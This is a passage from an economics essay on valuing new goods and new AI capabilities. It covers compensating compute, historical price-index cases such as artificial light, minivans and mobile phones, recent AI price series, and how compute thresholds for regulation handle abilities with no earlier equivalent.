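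Economists call such losses external costs, and studies of the AI market can omit them too. Zhang and colleagues compare the race between model developers with what a planner would choose and conclude that developers invest too little in capability. Their planner counts the developers' profits, the gains of their business customers and the cost of compute. This is a reasonable way to study competition, but the conclusion could change if extra capability also harmed people outside the market.

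Subtracting the harm from the compensating compute would be difficult, because victims may use no AI and so have no compute budget in which to express their losses. A dangerous ability may also use little compute. If one unit of compute in a million went to designing a weapon, the formula with σ at 1.5 would give 1.000002, however many people the weapon could kill. The figure is therefore not evidence of whether an ability is safe or benefits society.

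### When the question allows no substitute

A regulator worried about that weapon wants to know whether a model can help design it, and perhaps how much compute an older method would need to do the same. More summaries, translations or computer code are irrelevant to these questions. They are also irrelevant when a researcher asks what it would take for an older method that levels off below 60 percent on a particular test to score 70 percent.

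Compensating compute can't supply the missing number in these cases, because it relies on the user exchanging one ability for others, and no exchange is possible when the question is about one specific ability. The CEG is the right measure here, but it remains undefined if the older method can never reach the target.

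## Pricing the task instead of the method

When a product has no earlier price, an economist can look for an earlier price for what the product does. The invented household could not hire a video recorder in year 1, but it could buy a cinema ticket. If the economist counts evenings with a film instead of recorders, the recorder becomes a cheaper source of something already on sale, and the calculation no longer needs a reservation price. The same approach may work for AI. Translators, programmers or analysts may already have been charging for a task that older models could not do with any amount of compute.

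### Light from fires, candles and bulbs

The best-known example is artificial light. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, chose it because illumination stays the same service however people produce it. A lumen is a unit of brightness (a 60-watt bulb gives about 860), and a lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour. For each device, from open fires to modern lamps, he compared the light it gave with the energy it used. He then used the fuel price to calculate the cost of 1,000 lumen-hours, and divided that by the hourly wage to get the hours of work needed to buy them.

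HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his efficiency figures. The last column here follows from them.

| Device | Lumens per watt | Energy for 1,000 lumen-hours (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 | 16.8 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 | 9.9 |
| Whale-oil lamp | 0.13 | 7.4 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 | 0.38 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 | 0.07 |
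| Compact fluorescent, 1992 | 68.3 | 0.015 |

In the Stone Age, gathering enough wood for 1,000 lumen-hours of light took about 58 hours of work. By 1800 the same light took about five hours. In a radio interview carried by WFDD, Nordhaus said that a day's labour bought ten minutes of light in Babylon and about five hours with kerosene. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour and the wage is $12 an hour, earning enough to power the 1992 lamp for 1,000 lumen-hours would take less than half a second, roughly 40,000 times less than in 1800.

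Conventional price indices missed almost all of this. *The Trouble with GDP* (2017) reports that an index of the prices of things people bought to make light rose three- to fivefold between 1800 and 1992. *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* (Bresnahan and Gordon, 1996) reports that the price of light itself fell to about a three-hundredth of its 1800 level over the same period. Nordhaus estimated that the conventional approach therefore overstated the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

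The gap arises when people change devices. Suppose 1,000 lumen-hours cost $1.00 from lamp oil and 40 cents from gas. A conventional index tracks the price of oil until households switch, then the price of gas. It treats the 60-cent difference as a difference between two products, so it misses the largest fall in the price of light. An index of the price per lumen-hour includes that fall.

Pricing the task solves the problem of the missing price, but it doesn't settle how much better off people became. According to AIER, an American economics institute, light use per person was about 1,100 lumen-hours a year in 1800 and 13 million in 2000. At the 1800 price of five hours' work per 1,000 lumen-hours, the 1800 amount would take five and a half hours of work a year and the 2000 amount would take 65,000, more than seven times the number of hours in a year. Cheap light is therefore worth between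 5.5 and 65,000 hours of work a year to each person, depending on whether one prices the old basket or the new one. Both figures are finite, which improves on an infinite reservation price, but narrowing the range still requires a demand curve.

Nordhaus also speculated about the whole economy. In official figures, American real wages rose 13-fold from 1800 to 1992. After allowing for similar errors in other goods, he estimated a rise of 40-fold on cautious assumptions and 190-fold on bolder ones. The economist Charles Hulten used these figures to work backwards from disposable income in 1991, about $17,200 a person. In 1991 dollars, the average American of 1800 would have had $1,300 a year on the official figures, $430 on the cautious estimate and $90 on the bold one. Bresnahan and Gordon agree that such incomes are hard to believe.

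Hulten's arithmetic is a good reason to distrust the extrapolation, but it gives less reason to doubt the figures for light. Nobody could have eaten for a year on $90 at 1991 prices, and food is one of the things whose price did not collapse. Bresnahan and Gordon use two mail-order catalogues, from 1893 and 1993, to illustrate the difficulty. With $1,000 to spend, most people would want to spend the first few hundred dollars on steak and work trousers at 1893 prices, and the rest on video recorders in 1993.

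### What made a minivan worth having

The characteristic of light that matters most is its quantity, whereas a car has many important characteristics, such as size, comfort and fuel consumption. In a characteristics model, buyers value a product for the characteristics it combines, so a new product can be a new combination of familiar ones. If the researcher knows what buyers will pay for each characteristic, they can work out most of the new product's value from its specification.

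Petrin (2002), in *Quantifying the Benefits of New Products*, applied such a model to the minivan, which Chrysler launched in 1984 as the Dodge Caravan and sold 170,000 of in the first year. In his model, each household picks the vehicle with the highest score:

score = a × log(income − price) + (tastes × characteristics) + unrecorded quality + random taste.

The first term covers what the household has left to spend on other things. The second adds up the vehicle's features, each weighted by how much the household cares about it. Unrecorded quality is the same for all households and includes anything missing from the data, such as styling. Random taste is drawn separately for every household and every vehicle.

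Petrin had sales, list prices and features for vehicles sold in the United States from 1981 to 1993. He also had a government survey of household spending, which contained 120 minivan purchases. The survey had too few buyers of each vehicle for him to study individual choices, so he used averages and required his model to reproduce them. For example, minivan buyers had families of 3.86 people on average, compared with 2.87 for all buyers of new vehicles.

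He estimated the gain to a minivan buyer in four ways, in dollars of 1982–84.

| Demand model | Average gain per buyer | Part due to the van's features | Part due to random taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tastes for everyone | $13,652 | −$81,469 | $95,121 |
| Same tastes, with instruments for price | $7,414 | −$44,249 | $51,663 |
| Tastes that vary between households | $3,171 | −$820 | $3,991 |
| Varying tastes, with the survey averages | $1,247 | $851 | $396 |

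The first model implies that buyers would have paid $22,374 on average for a van that cost less than $9,000, and that they hated its features and bought it for reasons the data do not contain. The same fault created the false gain from the blue bus. The model gives each household a new random draw for every added product and counts the few very high draws as welfare. Once Petrin's model had to match the buyers' family sizes and incomes, it attributed the sales mainly to large families' taste for the van.

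The last estimate deserves more trust because the fourth model matched buyers' incomes more closely. It put the average minivan buyer's income at $36,091, near the survey figure of $39,476, while the third model put it at about $99,000.

Petrin's results also bear on the dispute between Hausman and Bresnahan over how a launch affects other prices. In his calculations, Chrysler's rivals cut the prices of competing station wagons and large saloons by around 1 percent, while Chrysler charged 2 to 3 percent more for two of its own wagons. The cuts mattered more, and people who did not buy a minivan received about 43 percent of the consumer gain in 1984 through lower prices. Over five years consumers gained $2.8 billion, compared with a reported development cost of $700 million.

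### When the feature is new

Petrin's model includes being a minivan as one of a vehicle's features. He could estimate how much buyers valued it because his data run to 1993. A researcher in 1983 could have used sales of other vehicles to value the Caravan's size and front-wheel drive, but would have had no minivan sales to show what being a minivan was worth.

Bresnahan and Gordon use two inventions to distinguish goods that repackage existing features from goods that introduce new ones. An electronic calculator repackages what slide rules and mechanical calculators already did, so a characteristics model can value it using existing prices. The first antibiotic killed bacteria inside the body, which no earlier drug could do. Because that feature had no earlier price, the economist still needs a reservation price, but for killing bacteria instead of for the drug.

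CT scanners show how much a price index can miss in such cases. In *Product Innovations, Price Indices and the (Mis)Measurement of Economic Performance*, Trajtenberg (1990) estimated that their real price, adjusted for their value to buyers, fell by 55 percent a year in their first decade, which compounds to a fall of about 3,000-fold. An index that adjusted prices for the scanners' measured features captured only a small fraction of this decline, and an unadjusted index showed prices rising.

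Computers are a closer parallel to AI. Greenstein (1994), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, argued that many buyers wanted larger machines for their new capabilities as well as their lower prices. A program that needs more capacity than any existing machine has cannot run on two smaller machines, however cheap they are. Greenstein therefore treated a machine that could do a previously infeasible task as a new good. By his estimates, these new capabilities accounted for up to half of the gain to computer buyers in the 1970s.

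In the 1980s, by contrast, most mainframe buyers started the decade with a small system and still bought a small one at the end, as Brown and Greenstein found in *How Much Better is Bigger, Faster & Cheaper?* Quality-adjusted prices fell by 25 to 30 percent a year, but buyers' computer-related cost of living fell by only 10 to 15 percent. New capabilities are worth little to people whose tasks the old machines could already handle.

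### The price of a human doing the task

People could usually be paid to do the tasks that older AI models couldn't, so a newer model's price for a task can be compared with theirs. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* makes this kind of comparison for arithmetic, between computers and people with pencil and paper. It finds much larger price declines than official statistics do.

If an office pays an analyst $60 an hour and a news briefing takes two hours, the briefing costs $120. A new model then writes an equally good one using two GPU-hours. If the office can rent out its chips, or rent more, at $3 per GPU-hour, the model's briefing costs $6, and the analyst's fee would buy 40 GPU-hours. The office will never give up more than 40 GPU-hours for a briefing, because above that price it would hire the analyst. Even a CES demand curve, which would otherwise continue to an infinite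 price, therefore stops at 40 GPU-hours.

Suppose the office ordered 5 briefings a month at $120 and now orders 20 at $6. Each briefing is $114 cheaper, so the gain is between 5 × $114 = $570 and 20 × $114 = $2,280 a month. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is between 190 and 760 GPU-hours. If the office has 1,000 GPU-hours a month, its compensating compute is between 1.19 and 1.76, or about 1.48 if the demand curve is a straight line between the two points.

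These limits rest on much better evidence than Hausman's reservation price or the CES formula. The office has ordered briefings at both prices, so the calculation does not extend a demand curve to prices nobody has paid. It assumes only that the office does not order more briefings when the price rises.

Other assumptions matter more. The two briefings have to be equally good, and the office must not care who wrote them. If somebody must spend 15 minutes checking the model's version, at a cost of $15, the office will spend at most 35 GPU-hours on it. Speed can also make the two briefings different services, since a briefing that takes an analyst two hours is no use to someone who needs it in two minutes.

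The conversion also depends on the rental price of a GPU-hour. If that price halved, the analyst's fee would buy 80 GPU-hours instead of 40, although neither the analyst nor the briefing had changed. The result is an amount of compute for running models, not for training them.

The price of having a person do the task is also a more reliable cap on what one office would pay than on what all offices together would pay. Ten million briefings a day would take 2.5 million analysts working eight hours each. Analysts' wages would rise long before offices ordered that many, so today's wage is too low a cap for the whole market.

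If ordinary software can do the task, the cap may be close to zero. Toolformer had a large CEG on mathematics, but a user who only needed arithmetic could have used a calculator directly for almost nothing.

### Proofs that nobody could buy

Some tasks had no reliable supplier at any price. Mathematicians had been trying since 1991 to prove the local smoothing conjecture, a statement about how sharply waves can focus. A buyer could pay them to work on it, but they could not guarantee a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the conjecture.

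One could still estimate a price from the cost of trying. Suppose a team costs $2 million a year and has a 1 percent chance of finding a proof each year. The expected cost of a proof is then $200 million. If the chance is 0.1 percent, the expected cost is $2 billion, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The estimate is finite as long as the chance is above zero, but it is little help when it could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

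It may be better to estimate the value of having the proof earlier. If mathematicians would have proved the conjecture in 2046 without AI, the models made the proof available twenty years sooner. If each of those years has a finite value, so do all twenty together. This approach avoids pricing something nobody could have bought, but it requires guessing when mathematicians would have found the proof without AI, which can no longer be observed.

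A proof also lacks an ordinary demand curve. It only has to be found once, after which anyone can read it for free, so its value is the sum of what it is worth to all its readers, including future ones. A prize gives a lower limit on that value. For example, the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its Millennium Prize problems, so at least one buyer thinks a solution is worth that much.

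The cost of producing a proof is easier to find than its value, but it doesn't measure that value. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) covers OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Company executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", with roughly 10,000 agents at work. At $3 per GPU-hour, each million dollars would buy about 330,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI might have spent that money for publicity on a theorem with few uses, or it might have obtained something worth far more than it paid.

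A task can also seem impossible only because nobody has requested it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems, found by the company's model Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that two other models, Sol and Fable, then proved one of these results in their ordinary chat interfaces. He describes an overhang of proofs that models could have found if somebody had asked. Knowing that a problem has been solved may help, if only because people then know which problem to give a model. Still, somebody could probably have bought the proof that Sol and Fable found before Astra's result, for the price of a long chat.

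### Asking people what they would accept

Many AI services are free, so sales reveal little about their value even when millions of people use them. Economists can instead estimate that value by offering users money to stop using them. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* reports what people said they would accept to lose access to various digital services, and checks the answers against experiments in which participants risked really losing the service. Brynjolfsson (2025) presents GDP-B, a framework that uses reservation prices to add the benefits of new and free goods to the national accounts.

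In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered American users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar tools money to give up all such tools for a month. Each person received one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value users place on a month's access.

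In March 2026, users valued the tools at an average of $124.50 a month, based on 1,908 usable responses, up from $98 in July 2025. The median was only about $11, so a minority of users account for most of the value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and twelve months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year. The tools' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14 billion. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen updates the surplus to $183 billion for July 2026, when there were more users than in March but the average value per user was slightly lower.

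The $500 limit has a large influence on these totals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

share who refuse = 1 / (1 + (offer / median)^b),

and their published average and median imply that b is about 0.41. At high offers, doubling the money therefore reduces the share who refuse by only about a quarter. Each doubling adds more to the area than the one before, as on a demand curve with an elasticity below 1, and without a limit the average would be infinite. With a limit of $1,000 it would be about $200 a month, and with a limit of $5,000 nearly $600.

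Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because 12 percent of respondents refused even $500. That is reasonable, since those people evidently want more than $500. But the fitted curve puts the share refusing $500 at about 18 percent. It already overstates refusals at the top of the range, so it can't be used to estimate them at higher prices. The survey supports a substantial value for users as a group but doesn't establish an upper limit.

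No one in the 2026 survey had to give anything up, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical answers may be biased. They argue that the bias should be similar in each wave, which makes the growth more reliable than the level. This is reasonable for the average, but the median has been erratic. Collis's figures for 2024 show about half of users refusing $3, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a median of 52 cents from a small survey that December.

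People may also ask more to give up a service than they would have paid to get it. Bresnahan and Gordon point out that someone who lives in a suburb built for driving would be badly off without a car, though their grandparents were not, because they could walk to the shops. Similarly, the payment demanded by a person who has reorganised their work around a chatbot includes compensation for having to change back.

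The question is too broad to value a single new ability, because it takes away every AI tool, including everything older models could do. A survey could instead offer people money to use last year's model for a month. Their answers would show how much they value the improvement. At $3 per GPU-hour, an average of $30 would be worth 10 GPU-hours a month. To value one ability, the experiment would have to switch off only that ability in the new model.

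## How statistical agencies and AI studies treat what is new

Running surveys or estimating demand curves for a single product takes months, but statistical offices have to publish a price index every month. They therefore use a simpler routine. They usually wait until a new good has been on sale for some time, then add it in a way that leaves the index unchanged when it enters. Studies of AI prices follow a similar routine.

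### Linking

Suppose the office adds the video recorder to the invented household's basket in year 3, when the hire price has halved to $6.50. Bread and tickets cost the same as in year 2, so the old basket still costs $310 and the index is still 103.3. The new basket of 80 loaves, 16 tickets and four months of hire costs $274. The office sets $274 equal to 103.3 and measures later changes from there. It doesn't compare $274 with $310, because the baskets contain different things. If the hire price falls to $5 in year 4, the new basket costs $268 and the index falls to 103.3 × 268/274, or 101.1.

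Statisticians call this linking. The table compares it with two alternatives.

| Treatment of the recorder | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked in year 3 | 103.3 | 103.3 | 101.1 |
| Linked in year 2 | 103.3 | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| Year 1 price of $29 assumed (Fisher index for the first step) | 93.3 | 85.2 | 83.4 |

The first row leaves out both the launch and the halving of the price. The second row, the chained index from before, leaves out only the launch.

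In practice, new goods often waited a long time to enter price indices. In the United States, a good that fitted no existing category had to wait until the categories were revised, about once a decade. According to the National Research Council, Americans bought about 400,000 video recorders in 1978, at more than $1,200 each. By the time the recorder entered the Consumer Price Index in 1987, they were buying almost 12 million a year at under $500. Even so, the delay changed the whole index by well under a tenth of 1 percent, because recorders made up only about 0.1 percent of consumer spending.

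In a narrower index the delay can matter far more. One study of computer chips found that the measured price index fell 29.2 percent a year if new chips entered it one year after launch, 20.1 percent if they entered after three years, and hardly at all after five. But late entry doesn't always overstate inflation. Some companies launch a product cheaply to win customers, and one study of prescription drugs found that their relative prices fell for about six years and then rose.

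### Fifteen years without mobile phones

Commercial mobile service began in Chicago in late 1983, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics didn't add it to the index until February 1998, when more than 55 million Americans were using it. Hausman reports that adding it had no effect on the index, because the Bureau reported the same price as in the previous month. He calculated that the Bureau had missed about half of the fall in price since the launch, and would have missed about a quarter if it had added the service in 1988.

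According to the official index, telecommunications prices rose by about 1.1 percent a year from 1988 to 1997. After correcting the index, Hausman estimated that they fell by about 0.8 percent a year, and he put the error at between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points. His first estimate of the error was higher, at 2.3 points, according to *Ignoring Cell Phones Biases CPI Upward* (1997), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

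Those figures concern the price of phone service. Hausman's estimates of its value to users vary much more. The 1997 summary reports a gain of about $24 billion for 1996, roughly what Americans spent on mobile service that year. Under his straight-line approximation, the gain equals spending only if the elasticity of demand is about −0.5. If the elasticity were −0.5 at every price, the gain would be infinite. *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the Consumer Price Index* (Hausman 2003) puts the gain at more than $50 billion for 1994, when far fewer people had a mobile phone. A statistical office could have used old price lists to correct for adding mobile service late, but to value the launch it would have had to choose between very different estimates.

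### An overstatement of 1.1 points a year

The best-known estimate of the index's total error came from the Boskin Commission, a group of economists whom the US Senate Finance Committee appointed in 1995. Its report, *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), concluded that the index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Because pensions and tax brackets were tied to the index, the Commission expected the error to add $1.07 trillion to the national debt by 2008.

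Gordon (2006), a former member of the Boskin Commission, reviewed its estimate in *The Boskin Commission Report*. Of the estimated 1.1-point error in the price index, 0.6 points came from new products and quality improvements, 0.4 from ignoring shoppers' switches between goods as relative prices change, and 0.1 from ignoring their move to cheaper shops. The members arrived at the 0.6 by dividing the index into 27 categories, judging the error in each, and averaging. They found no evidence of error in eight categories and the largest error, 5.6 percent a year, in appliances and electronics.

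The Commission accepted Hicks's theory but did not estimate any reservation prices. Its 0.6 points mainly cover measurable improvements in quality and the late entry of goods such as video recorders and mobile phones. It was asking for the second row of the table above instead of the first. Using the third row would have led to a larger correction.

Critics mostly attacked the Commission's 0.6 figure for quality change and new products, rather than its figures on switching. Moulton and Moses (1997), economists at the Bureau, explained in *Addressing the Quality Change Issue in the Consumer Price Index* how much the index was already adjusted for quality. Others objected that the Commission had neglected goods that got worse, had applied findings about one product to related products on little evidence, and had relied on judgements that no statistical office could repeat every month. Hausman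 and Nordhaus argued instead that the Commission had valued new products too cautiously.

Gordon answers the charge of guesswork by pointing out that assuming no error is also a guess. Nobody will ever measure precisely what the jet airliner was worth, he argues, but economists know that the surplus was above zero. This is a sound argument about the direction of the error but a weaker one about its size. Gordon himself later cut the 0.6-point estimate to 0.4 after his research on clothing and rents showed that the index had understated some price rises. He raised the estimate for switching by more than this cut, so his revised total for 1995–96 was 1.2 to 1.3 points.

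Later estimates for the US index are lower, partly because the Bureau changed its methods. Lebow and Rudd (2001), in *Measurement Error in the Consumer Price Index*, put the overstatement at 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.2, and attributed about half of it to quality and new items. The Brookings Institution's *Measuring inflation* reports a later estimate of 0.85 by Moulton, who had answered the Commission in 1997. Although Moulton was a prominent critic, his estimate is fairly close to the Commission's total. No one has narrowed the uncertainty about the part due to new goods very much.

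### Why the expert panel refused reservation prices

*At What Price?* (2002), the report of a National Research Council expert panel on the US index, has a chapter on new goods. The panel agreed that new goods should enter the index sooner, but concluded that the Bureau should not put reservation prices into it.

The panel's main reason was practical. A reservation price lies beyond the prices in the data, and the panel took the dispute over Hausman's cereal study as evidence that competent economists would not agree on one. An official index also has to be reproducible every month. Using a reservation price means restating the index for every earlier period, but Gordon notes that the monthly index can never be revised because legal contracts depend on it.

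Some panel members would have objected even to a perfect estimate, because they thought it a misuse of language to say that the birth control pill had lowered the price level when it had actually improved people's lives. Richer households may also value new goods more than poorer ones do, so the adjusted index could become a worse guide to poorer households' living costs. The panel preferred a separate, experimental cost-of-living index, which researchers could revise as their methods improved.

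Hausman replied that the Bureau had paid for most of the study and that the panel had largely accepted the Bureau's existing practice. Shops' checkout records now supply the quantities needed to estimate a demand curve, and his shortcut needs only one elasticity. This weakens the argument from missing data, but it doesn't answer the objection about the index's legal role, and the elasticity was the number in dispute for cereal. The panel's division of labour seems right, with a strict index for contracts and an experimental one to measure the value of what is new.

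### What offices do now

Statistical offices now add new goods to their indices sooner than they used to, but they still link the old and new baskets. Moulton, quoted in the Sun Journal, says more frequent updates of the US index have let new goods in sooner. The British statistics office, the ONS, revises its basket every year. It collects January prices for both the old and the new items, uses the old basket up to January and the new one afterwards, and joins the two series. With the February 2026 index, it began using supermarkets' checkout data for groceries. Hausman asked for this kind of data, but because of the annual link, a new item still has no effect on the index when it is added.

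AI services are only beginning to appear in these baskets. In July 2026 South Korea proposed adding cloud storage and software subscriptions to its basket in its five-yearly revision, according to MLex's *Cloud, software services to replace peanuts in proposed South Korea CPI basket* (2026). In *Ukraine's Statistics Service to update consumer set, may include online subscriptions*, the head of the service doubted that a ChatGPT subscription would enter the next update but thought a bundle such as Google One might.

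### The falling price of a fixed score

Researchers have meanwhile built their own price series for AI. The usual design fixes a score on a benchmark and follows the cost of reaching it. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a test. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the whole test, so a model that charges little per token but writes very long answers doesn't look cheap. They then fitted

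log(cost of the test) = b₀ + b₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + b₂ × date.

The coefficient b₂ measures how fast the cost falls at a constant score. The main results come from models that offered the best value at release, meaning no earlier model had scored higher for less money.

| Test | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
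| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

They summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. The software result is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost.

To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can run them, and divided out the falling price of chips. This left an improvement of about threefold a year. The figure depends heavily on the choice of models. For all open-weight models rather than the best-value ones, the same calculation gives 1.9 on mathematics and 0.85 on science. The science figure would mean that algorithms got slightly worse.

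Such a series cannot include a new ability until a model has it. Among models sorted by science score, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest range and 1.7-fold in the lowest. The first model to enter the highest range set its starting price, and only later cuts count as progress, just as a statistical office counts only the price changes that come after a new good is linked into an index.

Unlike the sorted data, the fitted equation gives a price for a score even at dates before any model could reach it. If a model first reaches some science score today at a cost of $10, the equation implies that the same score would have cost about $53 a year ago. The equation therefore can't show that a score was once out of reach, and neither can the straight line that gave Minerva a CEG of 1,200,000.

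Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much scores rose at a fixed cost. Among the best-value models on the science test, progress was about half as fast when they held cost constant. At that rate, a year after a model scored 50 percent, a model that cost the same to run would score about 66 percent, compared with 79 percent if spending could grow. This measure stays finite when an ability is new because it doesn't depend on what it would have cost to get the same result from the older model. The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Buyers who always want the newest abilities have therefore faced rising bills, even though the price of every established ability fell.

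### From prices to an index of AI output

Two 2026 papers go further and build indices for national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada working paper, estimates that US spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025. It converts this spending into a volume of output by dividing out price changes, separately for running models and for training them.

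The price index for running models groups those on OpenRouter into performance tiers and tracks the lowest price in each tier. The price per token fell 35-fold a year, but answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of the work fell roughly 16-fold a year. A new top tier joins the index only in the month after it appears. Suppose it opens in March at $60 per million tokens and costs $45 in April. The March index excludes it, and the April index includes its 25 percent fall in price. This rule prevents an expensive new model from looking like inflation, but it also leaves out any benefit from the new ability's arrival.

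Algorithmic progress enters in the other half, training output. Korinek and McKelvey use an earlier estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed performance falls by about two thirds a year, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency. Physical compute grew about 3.1-fold a year, and multiplying the two rates gives a figure close to the roughly ninefold growth they report for training output. Their economic index thus includes the growth of effective compute, which still depends on the choice of reference method.

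The combined volume grew by more than 2,000 percent a year, a figure that reflects the falling price of existing abilities more than the value of new ones. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. To support large corrections, they cite Hausman's first estimate for mobile phones, 2.3 points, rather than the lower range he gave later.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary paper for an NBER conference, counts new abilities as soon as a model launches. It takes the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026 and divides each by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Token prices fell by 38.5 percent a year with this adjustment and by 24.5 percent without it. The intervals are wide because only 19 launches were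 usable, and the one for the adjusted series runs from a fall of 56 percent to a fall of 14 percent. The paper uses a single index because the standard statistical adjustment for quality needs a stable list of features, and AI has often jumped ahead in ways that no such list covered.

Dividing by a score gives every new ability a finite value, but that value depends on where the scale's zero is set. Based on the growth rates that Bontadini and colleagues quote, the leading score rose by about a third over the three years, from roughly 119 to 156. If the zero were set 100 points higher, the same models' scores would have nearly tripled, from roughly 19 to 56. The draft paper also seems to contain a discrepancy, because adjusting for a rise of a third would lower the final token price from $21 to about $16, but the paper gives about $8.

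They also give six expensive launches a quarter of the normal weight, reasoning that a company with no rivals can charge more than the price that will last. This makes sense for estimating a trend, but a high launch price may also be the first evidence of what buyers will pay for something no other model can do, and reducing its weight discards some of that evidence.

| Study | What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price | When a new ability enters |
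|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | Once a model has reached the score |
| Korinek and McKelvey | A tier of performance | 16-fold | The month after the tier appears |
| Bontadini and colleagues | One point on a capability index | 1.6-fold | At launch, through a higher score |

The third figure is much smaller mainly because it tracks the prices of the newest models, which stay high, while the other two track the lowest price of something that already exists.

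### Reporting a gain that has no multiple

None of these series has an entry for a method with no finite CEG. A researcher could still report such a method in several ways, each better suited to some uses than others. The two most important uses here are forecasts of AI progress and rules for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

The simplest way to report a gain is to give a lower bound and the range tested, such as "more than 220, against models of up to 175 billion parameters" for WebGPT. This stays within the experiment's results. But a forecaster who treats 220 as the gain may underestimate it by any amount, and can't tell whether a method with a bound of 220 is better than one with a bound of 67.

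A lower bound on the gain in effective compute can show that a rule covers a model, but it can't show that the model is exempt. Suppose regulators require extra tests above 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, and a developer trains a model with 10²³ FLOP. If the gain is more than 220-fold, the model is above the threshold and needs the tests. If the gain is only known to be more than 67-fold, the model's effective compute is above 6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which could be on either side of the threshold.

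A researcher with whole scaling curves can instead give the CEG as a function and state where it is defined. In the two-curve example, it is 5/(3 − 2C) for C below 1.5 and undefined from 1.5 up. This keeps the most information, and a forecaster can see that the gain will grow as budgets do. However, the estimate is imprecise just below C = 1.5. At C = 1.4 the CEG is 25, but it would be 63 if the old method's ceiling were 59 instead of 60, and 16 if the ceiling were 61. The fits by Khatri and colleagues showed that repeated runs of one training recipe can differ by more than one point. A rule that used the function would be least reliable for the largest runs below C = 1.5, and would give no value for larger runs.

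Reporting the ceiling and the efficiency separately avoids the division that fails. Tadepalli shows that a forecast can use two such figures without merging them. In that model, AI progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if two returns both exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the number of times the output of a unit of compute doubles when cumulative research doubles. The return for the ceiling is the number of times the most a laboratory could produce with unlimited compute doubles for the same increase in research. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the ceiling (0.60 to 8.22), and both exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Because both returns must exceed 1, the lower one decides the outcome, and averaging them would hide this.

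The drawback of keeping two figures is that they don't give a single ranking of methods. A technique that raises the performance ceiling but slows early progress is better for a large budget and worse for a small one. The forecaster also needs a model, like Tadepalli's, to combine the two figures.

Regulators setting a compute threshold would use the two figures for different purposes. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites an estimate that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by 97.7 percent between 2012 and 2019. By 2019, a threshold set at AlexNet's compute would have missed equally good models trained with about a forty-third as much. Regulators can use efficiency figures to work out how far to lower such a threshold. In the two-curve example, a threshold of C = 10 catches old-method models that score 54.5 or more, and it would have to fall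 to 1.2 to catch new-method models with the same scores. That correction is always finite. But if models become dangerous at a score of 70, which no old-method model reached, there is no old threshold to convert. Regulators would have to find the compute at which the new method reaches 70, which is about 2.3.

The last possibility is a separate list of new abilities, giving for each the date, the cost per success and the older methods that failed. It would record what linking leaves out. The National Research Council backed a similar idea for price indices, a panel of experts to alert the Bureau to important new products. However, a list has no total, and a forecaster can't extend it like a curve. The Council also observes that no sharp line separates new goods from improved ones. The same is true of abilities, so the list's length would depend on how finely its authors divide them.

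Regulators could attach duties directly to a listed ability, such as helping to design a weapon, without converting it into an amount of compute. The drawback is that a developer can confirm an ability only by testing a model that already exists, whereas it knows the planned training compute before the run begins.
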